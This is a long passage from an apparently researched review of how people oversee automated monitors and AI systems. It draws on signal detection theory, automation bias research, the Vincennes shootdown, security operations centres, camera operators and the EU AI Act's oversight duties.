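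In experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave valid warnings too little weight but kept responding to warnings that had no connection with the true state. People's trust seems to change less than the quality of the machine does, so it is misleading to say simply that they trust machines too much or too little.

### Responding to alerts and to silence

Overseers have to decide how far to trust a monitor's silence as well as its alerts. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes between two responses. *Compliance* means acting on an alert, and *reliance* means taking no action, such as checking the raw data, while there is no alert. (Some researchers use "reliance" more broadly. For Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, it means choosing to use automation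 at all, while trust is the attitude behind that choice.)

How much overseers should comply with alarms depends on alarm precision, and how much they should rely on the monitor's silence depends on how often a threat is present when it is silent. Two equally sensitive monitors can differ greatly on both. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contacts are threats, and two monitors each have a d′ of 2. The monitor with a threshold of −1 raises many false alarms, while the one with a threshold of +1 misses many threats.

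| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision | Missed threats | Chance of a threat during silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 98 | 450 | 18% | 2 | 0.5% |
| Prone to misses | 50 | 20 | 71% | 50 | 5.4% |

An overseer should be quicker to act on alerts from the miss-prone monitor, but should also check more often when it is silent.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues studied these responses by tracking pilots' eyes as they flew a simulated drone. The pilots had to complete a mission, search the ground for targets and watch for faults in the drone's systems. One group had no automated help detecting faults, another had a perfect monitor, and two had monitors that were right only 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. The researchers reported results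 consistent with Meyer's distinction.

In two similar drone experiments, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks. Pilots who could not rely on the monitor to report every failure probably had to keep checking the instruments themselves, which left less time for those tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether compliance and reliance are independent. If they are, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms do more damage than misses. In their 2007 work, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. In another experiment, with monitors that were right between 55% and 100% of the time, both kinds of error reduced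 both responses, though false alarms mainly reduced compliance and misses mainly reduced reliance.

False alarms can also make overseers rely less on the monitor's silence, which is not necessarily irrational. If a monitor catches 90 of 100 threats and its false-alarm rate on 900 harmless contacts rises from 5% to 30%, the chance of a threat during silence rises from 1.2% to 1.6%, because fewer harmless contacts pass without an alert. That increase is too small to justify much extra checking, so false alarms more likely reduce reliance by lowering people's opinion of the whole machine. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues cite evidence that people lose more trust in automation when it fails at easy tasks. A false alarm about an obviously friendly aircraft is that kind of failure, while the overseer may never notice a miss.

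The evidence suggests that how people respond to a monitor's alerts and how much they trust it when it is silent are only partly separate. Lowering the monitor's threshold to catch more threats is therefore likely to make people respond less to its alerts (the cry-wolf effect), and may also make them trust its silence less.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead an overseer to miss a threat because the monitor did not report it (an *error of omission*) or to follow a wrong alert or recommendation despite evidence against it (an *error of commission*).

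The original studies used flight simulators. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a highly reliable but imperfect aid. People with the aid missed more of the events that it failed to report. They also followed its wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted their training and instruments that were always right. Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among professional pilots.

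A similar problem affects people who search medical images. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, reports that in earlier research on mammograms, computer cues helped people when they highlighted the right area and hindered them when the cues were wrong.

But following a wrong recommendation doesn't necessarily show bias. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) argues that weighing an aid's advice helps only people who can tell when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong. Others would do better to always accept the advice or always ignore it. Suppose an overseer is right 84% of the time and a monitor is right 93% of the time, as in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. If the overseer always accepts the monitor's answer, they will be right 93% of the time, but if they overrule it in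 a random half of their disagreements, they will be right only 88.5% of the time.

An overseer who always accepts the monitor's answer will repeat all its mistakes. An experimenter who looked only at the cases where the monitor was wrong would find a 100% error rate and might diagnose severe automation bias, even though the overseer had chosen the better policy. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, use the suitably cautious term "apparent over-reliance".

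This defence is weaker for the errors of commission in the simulator study, because people could have checked instruments that were always right. But checking takes time, and someone with several tasks might reasonably check a highly reliable aid less often. To distinguish bias from a sensible saving of effort, researchers would have to know how much time and effort checking takes and how serious each error is, and they would have to vary the aid's reliability. The experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review provide better evidence of bias than errors made with a good aid, because people kept responding to worthless warnings, whereas a sensible overseer would stop following a monitor once it proved worthless.

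### Adding an automated judge to the lens model

Signal detection theory can show that an overseer combines the evidence badly, but not why the overseer and the monitor disagree. To find out why, researchers can use the lens model and treat the monitor as a second judge of the same cues, as Bisantz and Pritchett did with collision alerts. The lens model equation then gives the correlation between the two judges' ratings, rather than between one judge's ratings and the true state.

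The equation becomes much simpler if the software always applies the same weighted sum. A linear model then reproduces its ratings exactly, so the second half of the equation disappears and leaves

agreement = G × R_s

where G is the match between the sailor's cue weights and the software's, and R_s is the sailor's consistency. If G is 0.90 and R_s is 0.70, their ratings will have a correlation of 0.63. If the sailor applied the same weights with perfect consistency, it would be 0.90. In this example, most of the disagreement comes from the sailor's inconsistency, so explaining the software's weights to the sailor would not remove it.

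A sailor who weighted the cues exactly as the software does would share its mistakes and add little, so more agreement between them is not always better. Researchers therefore have to compare the sailor's and the software's judgements with the true state as well as with each other.

Bass and Pritchett (2008) developed a three-stage procedure, called human–automated judge learning, to study how people use automated judgements. People first learn to make the judgement alone. They then make a judgement, see the automated one and give a final answer, which shows how far they compromise. For example, a sailor who first rates an aircraft's hostility at 40, sees that the software rates it at 80 and settles on 50 has moved a quarter of the way. In the last stage, people predict the automated judge's ratings, which tests whether they understand it. Someone may accept its ratings because they wrongly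 believe that they are based on judgements much like their own.

If researchers record only the final answers, they can't tell whether a sailor agreed with the software from the start or gave way to it. Asking sailors for their own judgement before showing them the software's makes this clear, but committing to an answer first may make them less willing to change their minds. An overseer who sees the alert first might behave differently.

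### Recommendations, evidence and explanations

A machine can also help without recommending an answer. In the word-puzzle experiment described earlier, Benk and Miller gave one group tools for exploring the evidence for and against each possibility, along with its uncertainty, but no recommendation. Three other groups received a recommendation alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. A fifth group had no AI.

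The groups were about equally accurate, but the groups that received recommendations had lower thresholds. The shift in c was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation (0.34, compared with 0.19 for a recommendation alone). People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had a threshold close to that of people with no AI, and they took the longest, about 49 seconds per puzzle compared with 29 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

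Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias, while AI-supplied evidence leaves people's decision thresholds unchanged. Their results support only part of this, because they don't show that evidence alone has no effect on the threshold. The group that received evidence without a recommendation had a threshold (c) 0.09 lower than the group without AI, and the uncertainty around this figure is large enough to include a shift of 0.19.

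A lower threshold can sometimes be better. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (estimated c of 1.16), so if themes were common, the recommendations may have moved people closer to the best threshold. People should lower their threshold when a good recommendation is "present" and raise it when it is "absent". The average c reported for each group combines these two cases, so it cannot show whether people adjusted correctly in each.

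Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect the threshold. Benk and Miller take this as a sign that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. But their participants were all members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professional overseers.

AI systems often present their answers with a *procedural trace*, an account of the steps supposedly taken to reach them. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how these traces affect an overseer's judgement. The overseers were five language models, so the results do not show how human overseers would respond.

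Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations for 19 requests, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and reasonable prices. Half the recommendations broke one of the user's requirements, and one of the customer reviews shown always revealed the problem. The researchers kept the recommendation and the content of the reviews the same but varied the trace, from no trace to a detailed account with a claim, sometimes false, that the critical requirement had been checked.

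In the main comparison, the reviews did not say which restaurant they described. On average, the models rejected at least 99% of the bad recommendations with or without a trace. But they also rejected 60% of the good recommendations with the most detailed trace, compared with 39% without a trace. Their sensitivity (d′) rose slightly, from 2.42 to 2.68, while their criterion (c) fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The trace therefore seems to have made the models more suspicious without making them worse at detecting errors.

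The researchers' adjustment for hit rates of almost 100% affects the exact values of d′ and c, but not the rise in false alarms. Three of the five models accounted for most of that rise. One of them went from rejecting 58% of good recommendations to rejecting 96%, while the two Anthropic models changed much less.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason was that a review could not be matched to a restaurant. Labelling the reviews eliminated this problem and reduced the false alarms, but the same three models still rejected more good recommendations when the trace was detailed. They sometimes treated missing proof that a restaurant met a requirement as proof that it did not.

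The models could see the evidence against every bad recommendation, so they had little chance of being fooled. A convincing trace might do more harm when an error is hidden. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot test this.

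## What do overseers do at work, and does overseeing AI differ?

In most of the experiments so far, volunteers judged a few cues and the researchers knew the true state. At work, nobody has a complete list of the threats that got through, so field studies can rarely give an overseer's hit rate or d′. They are better at showing which cues people could see, which ones they used and what else they were doing. Overseers in these studies often had trouble before they could weigh the cues, because the cue that mattered was on a different display, known only to a colleague or on a camera nobody was watching. People who oversee AI systems have the same difficulty and some new ones, but there is much less evidence about what they do.

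### The Vincennes and the airliner

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. They thought the airliner was an F-14, a fighter that Iran's air force flew. The ship's computers had recorded its sensor data, so investigators could compare the recordings with the crew's memories. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) describes where the two differed.

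The airliner was in the air for only seven minutes. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and one of its guns had jammed. To keep the other gun pointing at the boats, the crew turned the ship so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible air threat.

| Cue | What the crew believed | What investigators found |
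|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | The airliner sent only its assigned civilian code |
| Altitude near the end | Falling | Rising, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit |
| Speed | About 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Position | Away from the centre of the airway, unlike other airliners | 3.4 miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide |
| Course | Straight towards the ship | True, but the ship was a mile from the centre of the airway |
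| Radio | No reply to repeated warnings | True, but the pilot was probably not listening to that channel |
| Radar emissions | None, as with an F-14 that has its radar off | True, but no ship detected the airliner's weather radar either |
| Departure | From an airfield with F-14s, at an unscheduled time | True, but the flight was 27 minutes late |

The crew were wrong about the first three cues. The mistaken identification probably began when an operator selected the airliner on his equipment as it took off. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept picking up signals from around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty thinks unusual atmospheric conditions helped it receive a code from a military aircraft on the ground. The code appeared briefly near the start of the flight and never entered the ship's main tracking system.

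The crew were right about the other five cues, but these were weak evidence of an attack. Almost any airliner on that route would have flown towards the ship, because the ship was close to the middle of it. The lack of radar emissions also did little to distinguish a fighter with its radar off from an airliner whose radar the ships could not detect.

Reading the identification signal correctly would not have settled whether the aircraft was an airliner either. Iranian military aircraft had used civilian codes and sometimes followed airline routes. The signal could make it more likely that the aircraft was an airliner, but the captain still had to consider that an enemy might be faking it.

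### What the displays showed

The captain and his senior officers followed the battle on four large screens, which showed each aircraft's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude. After the mistaken identification, an operator labelled the airliner "F-14" on the large screen. Officers could therefore see the wrong label at a glance, but had to look at a smaller readout for the altitude, which might have made them doubt the label. The readout gave the altitude as a number and did not separately show whether it was rising or falling. The large screen also showed the airway as a single line, which made it hard to see that an aircraft three miles from the line was still well inside the airway.

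The crew member who coordinated the tracking information repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending. The senior air-defence officer passed this on to the captain without checking his own readout. The captain was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on what his officers told him.

Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but the investigators could not tell whether they had done so independently. Four people who each read the altitude provide much stronger evidence than one who read it and three who only heard the report, but a captain who hears only their voices may not know which of these has happened.

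The false report has at least two possible explanations. Navy medical specialists, who arrived after the hearings had ended, suggested that the coordinator was so sure he was watching an F-14 that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. They called this "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considers a simpler possibility, that the coordinator confused the altitude with the range, which was falling, or read out the range and others took it for the altitude. The recordings don't show which explanation is right.

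The crew's recent experience may also have made an attack seem likely. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and 125 of those challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's control centres in a single week that July. Crews apparently recognised most airliners without challenging them, so they would have come to expect that any aircraft they did challenge was military. That expectation was unreliable for an airliner climbing out of a shared airfield, because it was harder to recognise than one crossing the Gulf at high altitude.

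### What an accident report cannot show

The investigators knew from the start that the aircraft was an airliner, so the missed cues can easily seem obvious. An officer on the Vincennes did say that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge him. Two crew members on the USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, remembered identifying it as a pilgrimage flight and telling a senior officer, but that officer did not remember hearing them. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless, but he was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

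People's memories of an accident can also include things they learned later. One supervisor on the Vincennes remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet and six miles away. Fogarty concluded that the supervisor was remembering the altitude the aircraft had reached 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea.

The first official account was wrong about several of the main cues. The Los Angeles Times compared it with Fogarty's findings in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said that the aircraft was diving outside its usual air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour. It was actually climbing inside the corridor at less than 500 miles an hour. Anyone who had studied the crew's judgement from the first account would have thought the cues pointed much more strongly to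 an attack than they did.

Even with the recordings, senior officers disagreed about which mistakes mattered. General George Crist, who led the command responsible for the region, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He added that without the F-14 label, the crew would have kept treating the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer system.

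We cannot settle this disagreement from one case. To estimate how much weight a captain gives to altitude, a researcher would need many decisions in which the altitude varied. We also cannot separate the crew's sensitivity from their decision threshold. After an Iraqi attack on the USS Stark in 1987, new rules emphasised that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. That probably lowered their thresholds, but a single false alarm could come from a low threshold, a misreading of the cues or both.

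### Security analysts and their alarms

Researchers can study many more decisions in security operations centres, where analysts investigate the alarms that software raises about an organisation's computers and networks. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven centres. The table shows some of the survey answers.

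| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| My tools often raise false alarms | 14 | 4 | 2 |
| My tools often miss real events | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Most intrusion detection systems raise an overwhelming number of alerts | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| I often have to decide whether an alert is accurate | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| I sometimes detect attacks by experience and intuition instead of alerts | 11 | 7 | 2 |

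Most of these people had a clear view about false alarms, but nearly half were neutral about misses. We would expect this if analysts spend their days clearing false alarms and seldom learn what their tools missed.

The "99%" in the title is one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms at one centre that were false. The analyst said staff still had to look at them. Among the survey participants who gave figures, one said that one alert in 100 was a real threat and another said 50 in 200, so alarm precision would be 1% at one workplace and 25% at the other.

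Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a false alarm. One company sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale triggered an alarm about an attack. Analysts call an alarm like this a *benign trigger*, because the activity matches the software's rule but has a legitimate explanation.

Suppose 100 alarms include one attack, 90 benign triggers (harmless activity that matched a rule) and nine cases where the software misread the activity. The software applied its rules correctly in 91 cases, but only one alarm was a threat. A vendor counting correct matches could rightly call the software accurate, while an analyst looking for threats could rightly call it nearly useless. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most reported false alarms are benign triggers, but they base this on interviews and did not count the alarms.

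This ambiguity may explain why studies disagree. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, found disagreements between managers and analysts at these centres. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, participants in that study did not see false alarms as a major problem. Analysts who think of benign triggers as background noise might report few false alarms even if they spend most of the day on those triggers.

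Analysts have to know what is normal in an organisation to recognise a benign trigger. At one centre, analysts saw a surge of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team, who sat beside them. The networking team didn't know what it was either. The traffic came from a new security tool that someone had installed without telling them, which even a skilled analyst could not have worked out from the traffic alone. Analysts who work for outside clients may have even less context, because some clients will not share diagrams of their networks.

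An employer can also change an analyst's threshold for passing on an alarm. At centres that monitor other companies, analysts passed on many doubtful alarms because they were afraid of missing something, looking incompetent or causing a fine. This may be a sensible response to a job where people get blamed for a miss but not for a false alarm, although the customer's records would make it look as if the analysts were bad at telling real threats from false alarms.

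The American retailer Target made the opposite error in 2013. Its software detected malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action before thieves stole customers' card data. To judge that decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alarms the Minneapolis team received that month and how many were harmless.

### What logs and real alarms add

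Interviews record what analysts believe about their alarms, but researchers can count the actual alarms in logs. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts that one centre collected over four years, or about 79,000 a day. At one minute per alert, reviewing them all would take about 165 people working eight-hour shifts every day.

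The same centre had 227 reports of confirmed attacks from 2002 to 2022, or about 11 a year. At those rates, there would be roughly one confirmed attack for every 2.5 million alerts. The true ratio could be quite different, because one attack can set off many alerts and the reports leave out undetected attacks. Logs also do not record whether an analyst dismissed an alert after thinking about it or never opened it.

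In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested analysts' judgements more directly. They showed 12 employees real alarms from their own centre, asked whether each was a true security problem, and then asked why. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification.

This could be the skilled intuition that Klein described, but someone could also score highly by dismissing nearly every alarm. If 83% of the alarms were false, a person who rejected them all without looking would be right 83% of the time. The hit rate and false-alarm rate would distinguish these explanations. Even then, 12 people at one centre are too few to describe analysts in general.

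Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through senior managers, who forwarded the survey and arranged interviews with available staff. Analysts who were too busy to take part, or who had already quit because of the alarms, were less likely to be heard. At one centre, the researchers interviewed several people together, which may have made them less willing to criticise their employer or admit mistakes. Five of the seven centres were in the UK. The interviews are good evidence that certain problems exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

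### Camera operators

Security camera operators often have no alarm to tell them where to look. In *See no evil*, Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues reviewed observations of control rooms and laboratory research on attention. Operators sometimes had to watch up to 50 screens at once, and one person could be responsible for up to 175 cameras. In experiments, performance declined when people watched just four scenes.

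An operator who watched 175 cameras one at a time, for equal periods, could give each about four minutes in a 12-hour shift. If the operator switched cameras every five seconds, a full round would take nearly 15 minutes, and the operator would have about a one-in-seven chance of seeing any part of a two-minute incident. Real operators can see many screens at once and do not follow a strict rotation, but they still pay little attention to most of what happens on their cameras.

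Operators therefore choose where to look, often from experience or prejudice. A car park may deserve more attention after several thefts. But studies in the review found that operators frequently watched young men, especially those in hooded tops or baseball caps. An operator who mostly watches young men will mostly catch young men, which may seem to justify this choice even if the operator missed more serious offences on other screens.

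Some employers tell operators little more than to look out for incidents, and many operators say they have a "sixth sense" for trouble. Hodgetts and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged threats in simulated crowds. Crowd size, density and direction of movement predicted the participants' judgements, but participants were largely unaware of using these cues. Trained operators are also more alike in where they look in a scene than untrained people are. This suggests that operators learn something in common, but two operators can look at the same person and both misjudge the threat.

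Boredom makes the work harder. Researchers found that staff at one British college, who watched 11 cameras around the clock, had detected no incidents in three weeks. We can't tell from this whether nothing happened or the staff missed something. Staff doing this kind of work sometimes read newspapers and did crosswords to cope with the monotony. Interruptions usually make people lose track of events, but Hodgetts and colleagues cite work suggesting that a brief break in a long, dull watch can help people stay alert.

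Much of this review applies laboratory findings to control rooms. Its descriptions of crowded screens, long shifts and rare incidents come from observations of the job, but its claims about how much background speech or memory load reduces detection come mainly from other tasks. Those findings suggest likely problems but don't show how many incidents operators miss because of them.

### A framework for overseeing AI

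Gaube and colleagues propose a framework for AI in which a cue must be available and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The older cases show how each step can fail. An incident on an unwatched camera gives the operator no cue. The airliner's altitude was on the senior officer's console, but he did not look at it. An analyst may misinterpret a burst of strange traffic because nobody has mentioned the new security tool.

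Detecting a fault is not enough, so the framework also covers whether the overseer can do anything about it. A radiologist might notice that an AI system has missed a bleed in the brain but have no authority to change the report. An intervention may also take longer than the time available, or cost so much that staff are reluctant to use it.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers with different tasks. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, developers look at many reports and may retrain the system. In compliance oversight, someone checks whether the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. One person can work in more than one layer.

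Some faults are visible only across many outputs. Suppose a hiring system recommends 30% of male applicants and 20% of equally qualified female applicants. No single rejection shows the bias, so someone who reviews applications one at a time could miss it without making any mistakes. After 20 applicants of each sex, the difference could easily be due to chance, but after 500 of each, a gap of ten percentage points would be more than three times the usual chance variation.

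The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar and has not yet been shown to make overseers more accurate. An accompanying template has been applied to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Applying it to hiring showed that responsibility could fall between two people who were both formally overseers. The template is useful for finding such gaps in a plan, but it does not measure how many errors the two overseers would catch.

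Gaube and colleagues list possible cues but do not give their validities, which the lens model requires. To measure how useful each cue is, a researcher would need a set of outputs known to be good or bad and would count how often the cue appeared in each group.

### How does overseeing AI differ?

The reliability of cues can change when a developer updates the model. For example, an overseer may have learned that answers without sources are usually wrong. If the next version adds a plausible source to every answer, that cue will disappear even if the number of errors stays the same. Attackers can also make a screener's cues useless, but an AI update can change the cues for every overseer on the same day. However, the employer may know the date of the update and can check whether the old cues still work.

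Overseers of AI often get as little feedback on the threats they miss as baggage screeners do. Some AI outputs are easier to check. For example, an overseer can run a program and see immediately whether it works. But a working program can still be unsafe, for instance because it leaks data, and the overseer may get no feedback about that.

Outputs and logs can also exceed what anyone can read, much like the alerts at Yang and colleagues' security centre. Suppose 20 AI agents each produce 30,000 words of logs an hour. A person who reads 250 words a minute could read 15,000 words an hour, or 2.5% of the logs. If only one passage revealed a harmful action and the overseer read passages at random, the chance of reading it would be 2.5%, however good the overseer's judgement. Another AI system could choose what the person reads, but the person would then also miss any harmful action that system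 failed to select.

An overseer watching radar usually matches one set of readings to one aircraft. In systems with several AI models, the cue to a fault may be spread across them. One model might make an unsupported assumption, a second repeat it as fact, and a third act on it. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight of such systems may be infeasible. If so, telling overseers to pay closer attention won't be enough to fix the problem.

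### What people do with AI outputs and requests

Two studies provide some direct evidence that people miss errors by AI systems. Shaw and Nave used puzzles, and Shi and colleagues used questions that were closer to real oversight work. Both studies used volunteers and test questions, so neither measures how often trained overseers miss errors at work.

Companies also record how people respond when an AI agent asks for permission, for example to run a command or change a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of such requests. Most of the requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't necessarily show carelessness.

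Suppose two requests in 100 are harmful. One user refuses both and also refuses five harmless ones. Another refuses seven at random. Both approve 93% of requests, but the first user stops every harmful request, while the second stops 7% of them on average. To tell these users apart, someone would have to know which requests were harmful.

Overseers can also let an agent act without approving each request, and step in when needed. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. But the differences could also arise because people who disliked the agent stopped using it, or because experienced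 users give it different work. An interruption also does not show that the user had found a mistake.

The table separates claims that researchers have tested with AI systems from those that rest mainly on older work.

| Claim | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|
| People often accept an AI system's wrong answers | AI: reasoning puzzles with a chatbot |
| AI recommendations can move a person's threshold | AI: word puzzles |
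| Users approve most of a coding agent's requests | AI: one company's usage records |
| People miss more threats when threats are rare | Older work: baggage and other visual searches |
| Attention fades during a long watch | Older work: clock-watching and factory inspection |
| Many false alarms make people respond less | Older work: alarm experiments and simulated drones |

The claims in the last three rows probably apply to AI oversight too, since the overseers are still people looking for rare faults among many harmless cases. The effects may differ in size, though, because someone reading a long report for errors can recheck a passage, while someone watching radar may have only a few seconds to notice a signal.

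### The duty in EU law

Gaube and colleagues wrote partly in response to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include many systems used in hiring, education and policing. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, so it would not apply to a warship's crew.

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not be enough, since people's judgements in Levari and colleagues' dot experiment shifted even when they had been warned. The law also sets no hit rate for overseers to reach, so a company could provide a stop button and a warning about bias without knowing how many faults its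 staff catch.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4% of them. If they always make the same mistakes, both will accept 20%. Separate checks make independence more likely, but two people looking at the same blurred photograph may still make the same mistake.

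These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them on 27 July 2026, six days before many were due to begin. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

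## Which changes to displays, training and procedure make overseers more accurate?

Several changes have made people more accurate in experiments, but they fix different problems. An overseer who misjudges what a cue means needs different help from one who has stopped expecting threats. It also matters whether a change raises d′ or only moves the decision threshold, because a supervisor may be able to move the threshold just by telling staff to report more doubtful cases.

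### Telling people what the cues are worth

The simplest feedback tells people whether each judgement was right. People learn slowly about uncertain cues this way, because a good judgement is often wrong. A sailor who called every contact like the one in the first example a foe would be making the best possible judgement each time, but would still be told "wrong" 39 times in 100. If one cue is right 70% of the time and another 60%, the sailor would need about 180 contacts with known outcomes to clearly distinguish that difference from chance.

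Right-or-wrong feedback can also make people miss rare threats more often. Caruso and colleagues found that people's thresholds shifted more when they received feedback after every trial. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people checking for fake IDs, also found no support for feedback as a remedy. It adds that such feedback is impossible in real security work, because a screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the right answer.

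A trainer can instead give people *cognitive feedback*, which comes from a lens-model analysis of their past judgements. It can include the validity of each cue, the person's cue weights, and how well the two match. For example, a sailor might learn that an aircraft's origin is the most valid cue but that altitude has most influenced their ratings.

Cue validities, or how well each cue predicts the outcome, seem to be the essential part of feedback. *Effects of cognitive feedback components* (1994) repeated an earlier experiment and again found that people improved only if the feedback included information about the task. This makes sense, because people who learn only how much weight they give each cue can't tell whether those weights are wrong. The format of the feedback had little effect.

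Better weights should raise sensitivity, but the gain depends on how bad the old weights were. In the earlier lens-model example, the sailor's weights were already good (G = 0.90), so perfect weights raised achievement only from 0.50 to 0.56. If G had been 0.40, perfect weights would have raised achievement from 0.22 to 0.56. The employer also needs records of past cases with known outcomes to learn the cue validities, and has to update those validities when attackers change their methods.

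Cognitive feedback can also describe an automated aid. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), Seong and Bisantz had people identify aircraft using aids of varying quality and gave some participants lens-model information about their aid. Those participants performed significantly better and could compensate for a poor aid. Their trust matched the aid's quality more closely.

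Reporting an aid's accuracy may not be enough. Thiele, Jackson and colleagues (2020) had people make 20 hiring decisions with the option of using a formula. Some learned how accurate their own predictions were, some the formula's, and some both. None of this significantly changed how much they used the formula. Unlike an accuracy score, information about how an aid uses cues may help people recognise the cases it gets wrong. But hiring and identifying aircraft are very different tasks, so this is only one possible explanation.

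### Alarms with more than two levels

Designers can replace a yes-or-no alarm with a graded one. Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe *likelihood alarms*, which have three or more levels to show how likely it is that a threat is present.

The earlier monitor that was prone to false alarms illustrates how this helps. It watched 1,000 contacts, of which 100 were threats, and only 18% of its alarms were true. Suppose its designers split those alarms into two levels, so that it has three possible outputs, including silence.

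| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single level | 98 | 450 | 18% |
| Split: "possible threat" | 48 | 430 | 10% |
| Split: "likely threat" | 50 | 20 | 71% |

The monitor is no more sensitive than before, but the overseer now knows which 70 alarms to investigate first.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk report in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that three-level alarms can reduce the problems people have with yes-or-no alarms. In a later experiment, *Do we really need more stages?*, the same researchers compared three-level and four-level alarms with two yes-or-no alarms, one with a low threshold and one with a high one. People responded to the alarms while doing another task, and the researchers measured how well the person and the alarm did together.

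Only the four-level alarm and the high-threshold alarm improved joint sensitivity over the low-threshold alarm. The high-threshold alarm also led to the fewest joint misses, even though the alarm itself misses more threats than the others do.

One possible explanation is that people often respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true. If they responded to a random 18% of the false-alarm-prone monitor's alarms, they would catch about 18 of the 98 threats it reported. The miss-prone monitor in the earlier example reported only 50 threats, but 71% of its alarms were true, so people who responded to a random 71% of them would catch about 36 threats.

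So before adding levels, a team could try raising the threshold of its existing alarm. This would be risky if overseers cannot find threats without an alert, because half the threats in the example would then go unreported. Extra levels help only if people respond differently to different levels. Zirk and colleagues were concerned that people would simplify the task by treating some levels alike. In Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people gained little from seeing the strength of the aid's evidence as a number.

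### Clearer numbers and more visible cues

Overseers who overlook the base rate will expect too many alarms to be true. They need Bayes' theorem to calculate the share of alarms that are true from a monitor's hit rate, its false-alarm rate and the base rate. The same information is easier to use as *natural frequencies*, which are counts that keep the base rate visible. For the earlier monitor with 9% precision, the counts would be 99 true alarms out of 1,098 alarms.

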